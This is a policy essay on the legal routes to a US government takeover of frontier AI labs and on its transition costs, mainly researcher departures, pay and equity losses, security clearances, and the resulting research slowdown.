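# The transition costs of converting private frontier AI labs into a government project

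## What would turning a private AI lab into a government project involve?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. The leading American-owned ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, all owned by private shareholders. For several years, politicians, researchers and commentators have argued over whether the US government should take over such companies. Some supporters of a takeover want the country to reach advanced AI before China does, and others think the technology is too dangerous, or too useful, to leave to its present owners. As of early December 2026, the government has not nationalized any of these labs.

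A takeover is any act that gives the government the power to direct a lab's work, with or without owning the company. Nationalization is a takeover in which the government also becomes the owner. The difference matters because the government could get much of what it wants from a lab without buying any shares.

### What an order can reach

A lab's most valuable product is its models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up a finished model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a think tank's critique of a draft Senate bill, describes them as billions of dollars of research in a file that fits on a thumb drive. Source code, training data and the records of past experiments are also files, and a government with the legal authority could demand copies of everything within days.

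The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, would require developers of the largest models to give the Energy Department their code, data, weights and training details on request. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day and could not release the model.

Compute (the chips, data centres and power that labs use to train and run models) is harder for the government to take over, because labs rent much of it. An order that binds only the lab would give the government the lab's right to use the equipment, but the cloud company would still own it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from June 2026, suggests that control over the release of models may end up shared among labs, cloud providers and governments. The government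 could also take over a lab's contracts to buy electricity or sell subscriptions, but customers could cancel.

American law offers no ordinary way to make a civilian researcher stay in a job, and the Defense Production Act, the statute that comes up most often in this debate, exempts employment contracts from its priority orders. Researchers who leave take tacit knowledge with them, which is know-how that no document or file transfers, such as how to tell a failing experiment from a slow one or which promising ideas the team has already tried and dropped. The government also cannot use an order to obtain money that investors have not yet handed over, and labs depend on new money for each round of computing.

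The government can seize what a lab has already made, but much less of what the lab needs to make future models, where most of the value in this industry lies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders note that frontier models lose their value within months, when a newer one appears. They are discussing the labs' weak finances, but the point also applies to a seizure. A government that got the weights but lost the staff would have a leading model only for a short while.

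### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. The act had seven parts, or titles, of which three remain in force. Title II let the president requisition property, the power that a straightforward seizure of a lab would need. Congress let it lapse on June 30, 1953, the Congressional Research Service (2024) told a House committee. Powers over prices, wages and labour disputes ended the same year, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

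Title I matters most for a lab. Officials put a priority rating and a delivery date on a contract or purchase order, and the company has to accept the order and fill it ahead of its other business (Congressional Research Service, 2026). To use this power, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously dislocating the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title III provides financial incentives instead of orders, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers, including one to arrange voluntary agreements with industry.

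In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful AI models report safety-test results and large computing clusters. Requiring these reports was a much lighter use of the Act than telling a company what to train.

An administration that planned a takeover around the Act would also be relying on a power that Congress keeps renewing for short periods and may soon narrow. The Act lapsed for some weeks in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved its next expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported in early September that the stopgap funding act had become law. A pending House bill, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41 to 0, would renew the Act to 2031 but let the president use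 Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.

### Six forms of takeover

The forms below run from the lightest to the heaviest in law.

| Form | Who owns the lab | Who directs the work | Who employs the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Shareholders | Managers, who must put government orders first | The lab |
| Minority shareholding | Shareholders, the government among them | The board and managers; the government has whatever votes the deal gives it | The lab |
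| Control of compute | Shareholders | The government decides who may train large models; managers decide the rest | The lab, or a government project that hires from it |
| Temporary seizure | Shareholders, who keep their title | The government, through the existing managers | The lab, in most versions |
| Contractor-run laboratory | The government | A federal agency sets the goals and a contractor runs the place | The contractor |
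| Purchase or outright seizure | The government | The government | The government |

Under a priority order, the Pentagon might require a lab to adapt a model for military use by a certain date, ahead of paying customers. The order would delay the lab's own plans, depending on how much staff time and computing it used, but would change nothing else.

A minority shareholding may not amount to a takeover, since a small investor can't direct the company unless the deal includes special rights, but it is the form in the news. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The government already holds part of the chipmaker Intel. Williams' *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership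 stakes in private companies* (2026) reports that a Senate defence panel wants guardrails on the Pentagon's equity investments and a board to oversee them.

Buying a large stake in a frontier lab would take far more money than the Defense Department has requested for the Defense Production Act. The department's fiscal 2027 request was about $30.4 billion, much of it for munitions, minerals and chemicals. The full amount would buy roughly 3 percent of a company worth a trillion dollars, the sort of valuation investors were discussing for OpenAI and Anthropic last summer.

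By controlling the supply of compute, the government could stop frontier training outside its own project while leaving the labs in private hands. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the Defense Production Act also lets the president control how scarce materials, services and facilities are distributed. If the government claimed enough of the advanced chips, nobody outside its project could carry out a frontier training run, the continuous computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces a model. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a literal reading of the statute seems to allow this, but that lawyers dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without the support of Congress or the courts.

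In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests a milder version, in which governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight. Both ideas depend on the small number of companies involved. Belfield counts five to ten that governments would need to watch, and many steps of the chip supply chain have only one to three firms.

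In a temporary seizure, the government takes possession of a company, leaves its managers in place and later returns it. The Truman administration did this to the steel industry in 1952, telling the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. Title II of the Defense Production Act is no longer in force, so a president who wanted to seize an AI lab this way would need another statute.

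The United States does most of its nuclear weapons research in contractor-run laboratories. The Energy Department owns Los Alamos, but a contractor runs it and employs the scientists, so they are not civil servants and need not be on federal pay scales. An existing AI lab could become the contractor for a government project, and many of its researchers would then keep the same employer and boss. Belfield outlines a gradual route to something similar, a partnership between the US, its allies and companies. Under it, the partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, and only later bring in the remaining private efforts.

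Most people picture nationalization as a purchase or an outright seizure. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for a taking of private property, normally its fair market value, so the government would have to pay even for a lab it seized against the owner's will. If the lab is part of a larger company, as Google DeepMind is, someone would first have to work out which parts of the company belong to the lab.

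The extent of the legal change is a poor guide to how much a form of government control would disrupt the labs. A government that cornered the chip supply could halt training at every rival lab at once without acquiring any shares. If it instead bought a lab outright and contracted the existing management to run it, researchers' daily work might change little despite the complete change of ownership.

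### Control without ownership

The heaviest forms may never be necessary. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers at Convergence Analysis, made the fullest case for this view in 2024, under the name "soft nationalization". They argue that private American labs lead the field and that advanced AI will bear directly on national security. Because the US government puts military and technological superiority near the top of its priorities, in their view it will neither leave the technology alone nor willingly slow it down. But the government wants particular kinds of control (over weapons uses, cyber operations, and what reaches China), and it can get those without owning anything.

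Cheng and Katzke list thirteen categories of policy levers, including oversight of daily operations, limits on customers, allocation of compute, rules on who may work where, secrecy rules for research, and shareholdings. They expect the government to use these a few at a time as its concerns grow, until the line between regulation and nationalization blurs. They regard full nationalization as a last resort because the industry had drawn more than $1 trillion in private funding by their count, the parent companies are among the largest in the world and have built their strategies around AI, and a forced transfer might damage the lead it was meant to protect. They describe one complete government acquisition, of a biotech start-up, in a scenario set in 2035.

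The weak point in this argument is that most of these obstacles belong to ordinary politics. An administration convinced that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was a year away would probably find a way past angry shareholders and awkward corporate structures. When critics raised this early on, Cheng and Katzke answered that ownership would still add little that control did not already provide. They also said that politicians would take years to become as alarmed as researchers, and that the government would try less drastic measures in the meantime.

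Events since then fit the first part of that forecast fairly well. The Cairo Review describes a June 2026 executive order that rejects licensing for new models but sets up a voluntary 30-day channel through which labs give the government access before release. It also recounts how the government brought about a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. Officials influenced the release of a commercial product without holding a share in the company and, as the article stresses, without a settled rule about who had the authority to decide.

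An article in the Cairo Review predicts that government involvement would escalate in stages. The first is visibility, through mandatory reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, with government access to training runs and a say over risky releases. The third is operational integration, which includes classified development work, secure facilities, government-directed allocation of computing capacity, and priority access to chips and power. "Hard" nationalization would become a serious option only if these measures failed or after a crisis. The sequence could speed up if a model crossed a recognized danger threshold, officials learned of a major advance too late, the military came to depend on the models, or there was a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough. In June, the article concluded that the United States was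 not close to formal nationalization, because a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly.

If the staged account is right, the final step of conversion would be smaller for a lab that had already moved its best models into secure facilities and obtained clearances for its staff. But that step would come in an emergency, when lost months do the most harm and officials have the least time to plan.

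Members of Congress have so far asked only for options. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department draw up proposals for overseeing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would also have the department study nationalizing AI labs. The Foundation for American Innovation opposes the draft partly for this reason. Neither the bill nor the draft would transfer a company to the government.

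Schneier and Sanders, writing in August 2026, propose nationalization for the opposite case, in which the labs fail commercially. They argue that training is expensive, rival models are much alike, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that lag by only a few months, so investors may decide that OpenAI and Anthropic are not worth owning. The government should then take over the companies and split each in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and the computing side would become a regulated public utility, like water or electricity. Employees would receive civil service pay, and anyone dissatisfied could leave. Investors and executives would get no golden parachute.

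This would be a full takeover, but its purpose is not speed. Schneier and Sanders want to limit the computing used for training and stop the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every kind of thinking. Their scenario also makes some costs of conversion look smaller than they would be in a race, because a failed company is cheap to buy and its researchers have fewer well-paid places to go. A government that took over thriving labs would have neither advantage. Market failure is also not the only public argument for nationalization. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) was still calling for it on October 30, arguing that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction.

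### Costs in months and costs in dollars

People who want a government takeover to speed up AI development expect the government to pool the chips and researchers that rival labs now use for overlapping work, and to give the combined project priority access to power, permits and public money. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence. How much faster such a project would go is a separate question, and hard to estimate.

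The transition costs count against that gain. They are the one-time losses of time, money or people that the change of control itself causes. If forty senior researchers resigned in the month of the takeover, for example, that would be a transition cost. The term excludes continuing problems with government management, such as a long wait for the project's budget every year.

Some of these transition costs delay the work, while others only transfer money from one party to another. Compensation is the clearest example of a transfer. If the government paid $500 billion for a lab and every employee kept working as usual, taxpayers would be poorer and shareholders richer, but the next model would not be delayed. If the government instead paid nothing, but a quarter of the research staff left and a half-finished training run had to start again, the project would be months behind.

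The stall is the number of months of normal progress lost in this way. It matters for a race because each lost month shortens the lead, the number of months by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Schneier and Sanders describe a lead of only a few months. If the stall lasted longer than that, the United States would lose, at least for a time, the lead that the takeover was meant to secure.

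Money costs and delays can't always be separated, because a money cost also causes a delay when work has to wait for payment. If the Treasury takes over the compute bills the same week private investors stop paying them, only the payer changes. But if Congress takes four months to approve the funds, the chips may sit idle until then. Legal disputes can also involve both, since they add lawyers' fees and can delay the transfer if a court freezes it.

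Large retention bonuses would make a takeover more expensive but probably shorter. The civil-service salaries that Schneier and Sanders propose would save money, but more researchers would leave.

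## Which researchers would leave, and where could they go?

No survey appears to have asked frontier-lab researchers whether they would stay after a government takeover. The best evidence is how they behaved in smaller disputes and what staff did when other technology companies changed owners. Judging from that, a lab might lose between an eighth and a half of its researchers in the first year. The share would depend mostly on the terms of the takeover, especially whether the government keeps private-sector pay and how much of the work it classifies.

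### Objection to military or state work

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, while OpenAI, xAI and later Google agreed. Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing (Nolan 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in court.

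Google's own deal prompted another letter. More than 580 employees signed it at first, including over 20 directors or vice-presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, but Google kept the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). In 2018, several resignations and a petition with thousands of signatures were enough to make Google give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage.

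The 2026 reports name very few people who resigned. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, left over its Pentagon contract after failing to get safeguards into it (OECD, *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal*, 2026). Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI over its Pentagon deal, but the company said she worked on hardware and was not a researcher (The Decoder, *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal*, 2026). DeepMind staff in Britain tried to unionize instead of leaving (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026).

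A takeover would probably drive out more researchers than these disputes did. The disputes were about what a customer could do with a product, and researchers who disliked the outcome could keep the same boss, salary and project. After a takeover, the government would direct the work itself. Press reports may also undercount the departures over these disputes, since people can leave a job without telling reporters why. On the other hand, objectors in 2026 had an unusually easy way out, because Anthropic was hiring fast and had publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. Even so, the press didn't report hundreds of them moving there.

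Older surveys also suggest that firm objectors are a minority. In 2019 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked 160 American AI professionals about Pentagon-funded work, and only about a quarter viewed it negatively. In another 2019 survey, Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. More than half strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but fewer than one in ten felt that way about military logistics software. Most people invited to take these surveys didn't reply, and both predate ChatGPT. The questions were also about projects, so the answers are weak evidence of how researchers would feel if the government ran their lab.

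How many researchers left would therefore depend a good deal on why the government took over. A project with a credible ban on autonomous killing might keep most of the people who signed the letters. Many more of them would leave if the government seized a lab to remove such a ban.

### Loss of pay and equity

Anthropic had personnel costs of $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026 and about 5,300 employees by the end of September, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is roughly $1.2 million per employee per year. Because the company had fewer employees in the first half, the true average is higher, and senior researchers earn far more than that.

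The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees, is capped at just under $200,000. Special schemes for doctors and some scientists go higher, but still pay less than a million dollars. If the government put a lab's staff on civil-service pay, as Schneier and Sanders propose, the average employee's pay would fall by more than 80 percent. Running the lab through a contractor could avoid that cut.

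Much of the pay at a lab comes as shares. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's staff at $232 billion when the company listed in November, an average of about $44 million each. But holdings vary widely. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and about 600 early ones more than $100 million. So nearly half the staff have less than $10 million, and some have much less.

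In a takeover, the government would have to pay employees for the shares they already own, which would give many researchers enough cash to retire. Shares that employees receive only if they stay for a set period would become worthless unless the government replaced them. Without a replacement, staff would lose one of their main reasons to stay just as the payout made it easier to leave.

The timing also matters because Anthropic's staff, other than the founders, could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of the current staff joined after that and probably still have a large part of their shares to earn.

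### Clearances and foreign staff

Normally only US citizens can hold a security clearance. In rare cases the government gives a foreign expert limited access to particular secrets. If the government classified a lab's most advanced work, it would shut out many of the people who do that work.

Frontier labs don't generally publish their researchers' nationalities, but figures for the wider field suggest that many of those researchers couldn't get a security clearance. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 percent of top-tier AI researchers at American institutions had a first degree from a Chinese university and 37 percent had one from an American university. The estimate covers universities as well as companies, and many of the researchers who came from abroad have since become citizens, so the share of lab researchers who couldn't get a clearance is certainly lower than the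 63 percent without an American first degree. About 30 percent is a reasonable guess.

Citizens would have to wait for security clearances. In 2024 and 2025, a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average, even excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Close relatives abroad or recent drug use can make the wait longer. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former technical employee of a frontier lab who writes as jhallard, estimated that American labs were about seven months ahead of Chinese labs in early 2026. If the government classified everything on the first day and made no exceptions, the time most of the staff would be unable to work would exceed that lead.

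No sensible official would do that on purpose. Interim clearances can come through much sooner, and a lab could keep most of its research unclassified while protecting the weights and a few key methods. The national laboratories already employ many foreign scientists on open work. But officials in an emergency might choose the simplest rule, and in June 2026 the government issued an order barring foreign nationals from two models.

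### Dislike of bureaucracy

The best evidence on how people react to a new employer they didn't choose comes from company acquisitions. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim 2020) used US Census records to follow about 230,000 people whose high-tech start-ups were bought in some 3,700 deals between 1990 and 2011. It compared them with people matched on earnings, age and sex whom the same buyers had hired in the ordinary way in the same year. In the first year after the purchase, 34 percent of the acquired workers left, compared with 12 percent of the ordinary hires. The gap narrowed later because those who disliked the new company had already gone.

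Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires chose the company, while acquired workers had no say. To test this, he measured how "entrepreneurial" each firm was by counting how many of its former employees had gone to start-ups. Acquired workers were more likely to leave when their old firm scored higher than the buyer. For ordinary hires, a similar gap between their previous employer and the new one made almost no difference. One worker told Kim that it took months to learn the buyer's processes and rules, and that avoiding mistakes had become the priority. Joining a federal agency would presumably be a bigger change for an AI lab than joining Cisco was for a software start-up.

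After an acquisition, the best-paid quarter of each firm's employees were more likely to leave than their colleagues. The difference appeared only after two years, possibly because the high earners were waiting for their shares. A government might therefore keep most of its best-paid researchers through the first year and lose them in the second or third.

The census records don't show whether people quit or lost their jobs, so some of the 34 percent may be layoffs. But Kim found that acquired workers who left were about as likely to end up unemployed as ordinary hires who left, which suggests that mass firing was not the main cause. He also excluded anyone who worked for the buyer for less than two quarters, about a tenth of the acquired workers, which makes the losses look smaller than they were. All the buyers were companies, so nobody in the study had to decide whether to work for the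 government.

A smaller study by the consultancy KPMG (2023) looked at 19 technology companies whose sale was announced in 2020. Annual staff turnover rose from 32–36 percent in the two years before the announcement to 55–71 percent in the two years after. This evidence is weaker because resignations were unusually high across the American economy in the later period, and KPMG had no comparison group to separate the two effects.

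The published version of Kim's work, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, found that turnover differed less between acquired workers and ordinary hires when the acquired workers had been at the start-up for a long time, when its founders stayed, and when the buyer kept it as a separate unit. A government could arrange the last two by leaving a lab's leaders in charge and running it through a contractor. It couldn't change how long employees had worked there, and most of Anthropic's staff have been there for less than two years.

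### Why the government could not make them stay

The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and American courts will not order someone to carry out an employment contract. Congress could in theory draft researchers, but only by passing a new law. Even then, as jhallard points out, nobody can compel a researcher to do their best work.

In most US states, an employer can at least try to stop people from joining a competitor. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has treated non-compete clauses as void since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 the ban has also covered contracts signed in other states. A government that took over a Californian lab would inherit employment contracts without these clauses, though it could still sue people who took files or trade secrets with them.

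### Where they could go

The easiest move is to another American lab, where the work and the pay are similar. Within days of OpenAI's board firing the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

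InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reports that signers wrote that they "may choose to resign", which is softer than a promise to quit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Altman came back within days, so nobody had to act on the threat. Many signers had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that might have collapsed along with the company.

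The letter is mostly evidence about how loyalty to leaders would affect a takeover. Microsoft had offered the staff jobs with the same boss, the same colleagues and plenty of chips. A government that seized one lab and fired its chief executive could provoke a similar revolt, and a rival could make a similar offer. If the government took over all the leading labs at once, staff would have no equivalent of Microsoft to join.

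Some researchers would start companies. Anthropic began when senior OpenAI employees left over disagreements about safety. But a new frontier lab would now need billions of dollars' worth of compute, and investors would worry that the government might take it over too. If officials also controlled the supply of advanced chips, the founders would have to stick to smaller models or to fields such as robotics and drug discovery. Plenty of researchers might find that attractive, and the government project would lose them even if their start-ups never competed with it.

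Moving abroad is harder for companies than for people. In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research argues that the president wouldn't need to ask Congress before stopping a lab from relocating. Moving chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them, so the government could forbid it under existing export controls. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions that involve foreign interests if there is an unusual threat from abroad, and Redwood Research thinks he could use it to stop transfers of money and model weights.

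A lab couldn't move abroad unnoticed. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier lab would have to move millions. If it left its chips and weights behind, it would still lose its American investors and bank accounts, and the US government could press chipmakers not to supply it. Redwood Research doubts that the staff's knowledge alone would be enough to compete.

Most of this argument does not apply to researchers who leave on their own. Redwood Research accepts that the measures probably wouldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own money, and the emergency-powers law exempts ordinary travel. The government could still prosecute people who passed on classified work, even from memory. It could also restrict what Americans do abroad, as it did in October 2022, when new rules required US citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping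 certain Chinese plants make advanced chips. A similar rule could keep most Americans out of Chinese AI labs. Applying one to jobs in London or Toronto would cause a dispute with allies, and it would not cover a French citizen who went home to Paris.

Any researcher who leaves is a loss to the project, but one who goes to China also helps China compete with the US. In 1950 the US government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. Five years later he left for China, where he led the missile programme.

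The last option is to stop working, which needs no employer and no licence. Many core researchers are already rich enough to do that, as jhallard notes, and have kept working mostly because they care about the mission and find the problems interesting. But they can afford to leave over a grievance that a colleague who needs the salary would put up with.

### Would retention pay work?

The obvious remedy is to pay people to stay. If the government offered 1,000 researchers $5 million each to stay for two more years, it would spend $5 billion, or half a percent of the price of taking over a company worth $1 trillion.

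Paying researchers to stay might be politically impossible, judging by what happened to the insurer AIG in 2009. The government had rescued AIG the previous September and owned almost 80 percent of it. In March the company paid about $165 million in retention bonuses to the division whose trades had nearly destroyed it. AIG had promised the bonuses before the rescue and believed it was legally bound to pay them. Within a week the House of Representatives voted 328 to 93 to tax such bonuses at 90 percent. The Senate never passed the bill, but AIG's chief executive asked everyone who had received more than $100,000 to give back at least half, and many employees returned some or all of the money. New York's attorney general found that 11 of the 73 people who received $1 million or more had already left the company.

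The public might be more forgiving of bonuses for AI researchers, who would not have just helped cause a financial crisis. But $5 billion is thirty times what AIG paid, and many of the recipients would already be multimillionaires. A bonus due in two years would only persuade researchers to stay if they believed Congress would still allow it then, and any who had read about AIG would have reason to doubt that. To reassure them, the government could put the money in an account controlled by an independent trustee or pay part of it immediately, although the part paid immediately would no longer give anyone a reason to stay.

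Retention pay would also keep only some of the people who might leave. It would help with employees who lose equity or dislike paperwork, but much less with those who object to military work, and not at all with those who can't get a clearance.

### A worked example

A hypothetical lab has 5,000 people, slightly fewer than Anthropic, and 1,000 of them do research. Under mild terms, a contractor runs the lab with the same managers and pay, and the government classifies only part of the work. Under harsh terms, staff move to civil-service pay under new managers, and the government classifies all frontier research at once. The table puts each researcher in one group, by their most likely reason for leaving, and shows first-year departures beyond normal turnover. The group sizes and departure rates are assumptions, loosely based on the evidence above.

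| Group | Researchers | Leave under mild terms | Leave under harsh terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm objectors to military or state work | 150 | 30 (20%) | 90 (60%) |
| Non-citizens who can't get a clearance | 300 | 30 (10%) | 210 (70%) |
| Citizens rich enough to retire | 200 | 30 (15%) | 100 (50%) |
| Everyone else, mainly over pay or bureaucracy | 350 | 35 (10%) | 105 (30%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 (12.5%) | 505 (50.5%) |

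The acquired workers in Kim's study had a departure rate 22 percentage points higher than ordinary hires. The same difference would mean 220 extra departures from this lab, which is between the two totals and closer to the mild one. That seems about right for a takeover that changed the employer but mostly didn't change pay or access to the work.

The clearance rule causes the most departures in this example. Compared with the harsh terms, letting non-citizens continue with unclassified research would retain 180 more people and reduce the loss to 325. Keeping private-sector pay and the existing managers alone would retain 140 more people from the last two groups, for a loss of 365. Doing both would reduce the loss to 185 people, about half of them firm objectors.

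If the government took over every rival lab at once, some of the last group would stay, because nobody else could offer them similar work at their old pay. This would not help non-citizens without clearances, because the same rule would presumably apply at every lab. Those on an H-1B, the standard work visa for skilled foreigners, would generally have 60 days after losing their jobs to find another employer, change their immigration status or leave the country.

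## How much would their departure slow the research?

The lab in the example above would lose between 125 and 505 of its 1,000 researchers, but its output wouldn't necessarily fall by the same percentage. Research at a frontier lab also depends on compute, which the lab would keep. Managers can also choose which projects to drop. If a tenth of the researchers left and the lab dropped the least promising tenth of its projects, it might lose very little.

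It could also lose much more than a tenth, because a few people contribute far more than the rest. jhallard estimates that a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. Even if pay exaggerates the difference in their contributions, the damage would probably depend more on which researchers left than on the number who did.

### How departures slow down the people who stay

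AI labs rely heavily on tacit knowledge because there is no settled method for building a frontier model. According to jhallard, experiments often succeed for reasons nobody at the lab can explain, and researchers make important choices under time pressure, partly by intuition. The lab's files will contain the settings researchers chose, but a replacement who doesn't know which alternatives they abandoned may spend weeks and a lot of compute trying them again.

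Some projects depend on one or two people. If only one engineer understands the software that keeps a large training run stable, and she resigns, forty colleagues may have to wait while somebody else learns it.

Reorganizing also takes time, though perhaps not much. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 researchers leave and each handover occupies two colleagues for two weeks. The handovers would take 400 weeks of work, which is less than 1 percent of what the remaining 900 do in a year, or about 3 percent of what they do in the first three months. The actual loss is probably larger, because the colleagues who could take over a difficult system are usually busy with other difficult systems.

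Reduced effort could slow the research more than the departures. If the remaining 900 cut their week from 60 hours to 50, the lab would lose a sixth of their working time. Mas (2006) found that when an arbitrator chose the employer's pay offer over the union's, New Jersey police officers made fewer arrests than in places where the union had won, and reported crime rose. Researchers who enjoy their work might react less strongly, but much of that work is voluntary overtime.

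### A former employee's scenario

jhallard combines these mechanisms in an imaginary dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon first obtains an existing model on its own terms, then the newest one. When the new model refuses some military tasks, the government forces the company to retrain it without the refusals.

Research first slows in ways that officials can't see. People stop working late, write more formal messages and document their decisions to protect themselves, and the retraining takes twice as long as usual. Three or four key people then leave within a month, probably senior researchers in alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. Managers reorganize the teams, new people take over fragile systems, and the delay spreads to the rest of the company's work on its models.

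Investors grow wary, and the government rescues the company in return for board seats and more classified work. This divides the staff into people with clearances and people without. Finally, customers leave for rivals. The lab loses the usage data that helped it improve its models, and the government ends up controlling a company that no longer leads the field.

jhallard admits to having invented the specifics and offers no measurements. The departures are the best-supported step, given what happened after company acquisitions and, on a smaller scale, in the disputes of 2026. There is also some evidence that teams suffer when they lose a leading member. The early slowdown is plausible, but nobody has measured it at a lab, and the doubled retraining time is a guess.

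The loss of position is mostly conjecture. It assumes the government coerces one lab while its rivals carry on as before. If the government took over all the leading American labs at once, customers could only switch to foreign ones.

### Labs and teams that lost key people

Between May and September 2024, OpenAI lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, its chief research officer, Bob McGrew, and another co-founder, John Schulman. It still previewed o1, its first reasoning model, that September and announced a much stronger successor in December. Much of the work on those models came before the departures, so they don't prove that the losses were harmless. OpenAI also dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than humans, within days of losing both the team's leaders.

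In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection AI, a smaller lab, and most of its 70 or so employees. Inflection kept its models but stopped competing at the frontier and turned to business customers. A government that seized a lab's weights but lost its staff would be in a similar position, although Inflection had few paying users and might have stopped competing anyway.

Hiring replacements hasn't produced quick results either. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited dozens of senior researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other labs, some of them for tens of millions of dollars. According to jhallard, Meta still had not rejoined the leading labs in early 2026. *The Moonshot*, Leicht's commentary on national AI strategies, describes Meta's Superintelligence Lab as still suffering from internal conflict.

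Leicht also reports that xAI now rents its compute to Anthropic. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, so the lab may have had more chips than its staff could use well. But weak results could have caused the departures, rather than the other way around.

Departures do less harm when people leave at a convenient time for the lab. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch put off leaving until the company had launched its new Muse models. Labs are also used to losing people one at a time. Luke Metz returned to OpenAI from the start-up Thinking Machines early in 2026 and had moved to Meta by August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). After a government takeover, dozens of people might resign in the same month, with no wish to wait for a launch.

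Studies of scientists and inventors give more precise estimates of the effect on colleagues. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay et al., 2010) followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. Xavier Jaravel and colleagues (2018) studied American inventors whose co-inventors died unexpectedly. Eight years later, the survivors' patents, weighted by citations, were down 15 percent, mostly because of losses in close-knit teams.

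Fabian Waldinger (2016) compared the loss of people with the loss of buildings, using the Nazi dismissals of Jewish scientists and the wartime bombing of universities. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing 10 percent of its buildings, and the damage lasted for decades. That ratio doesn't apply to AI research, which needs chips far more than 1930s science needed buildings. In an earlier study, Waldinger found that the dismissals didn't make the scientists who stayed less productive. Across the three sets of results, the effect on colleagues ranges from nothing to 15 percent.

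### How much of the research AI already does

Those scientists and inventors did their research themselves. At frontier labs, AI now does much of the work, and a government that seized a lab's weights would have that labour even if the researchers resigned.

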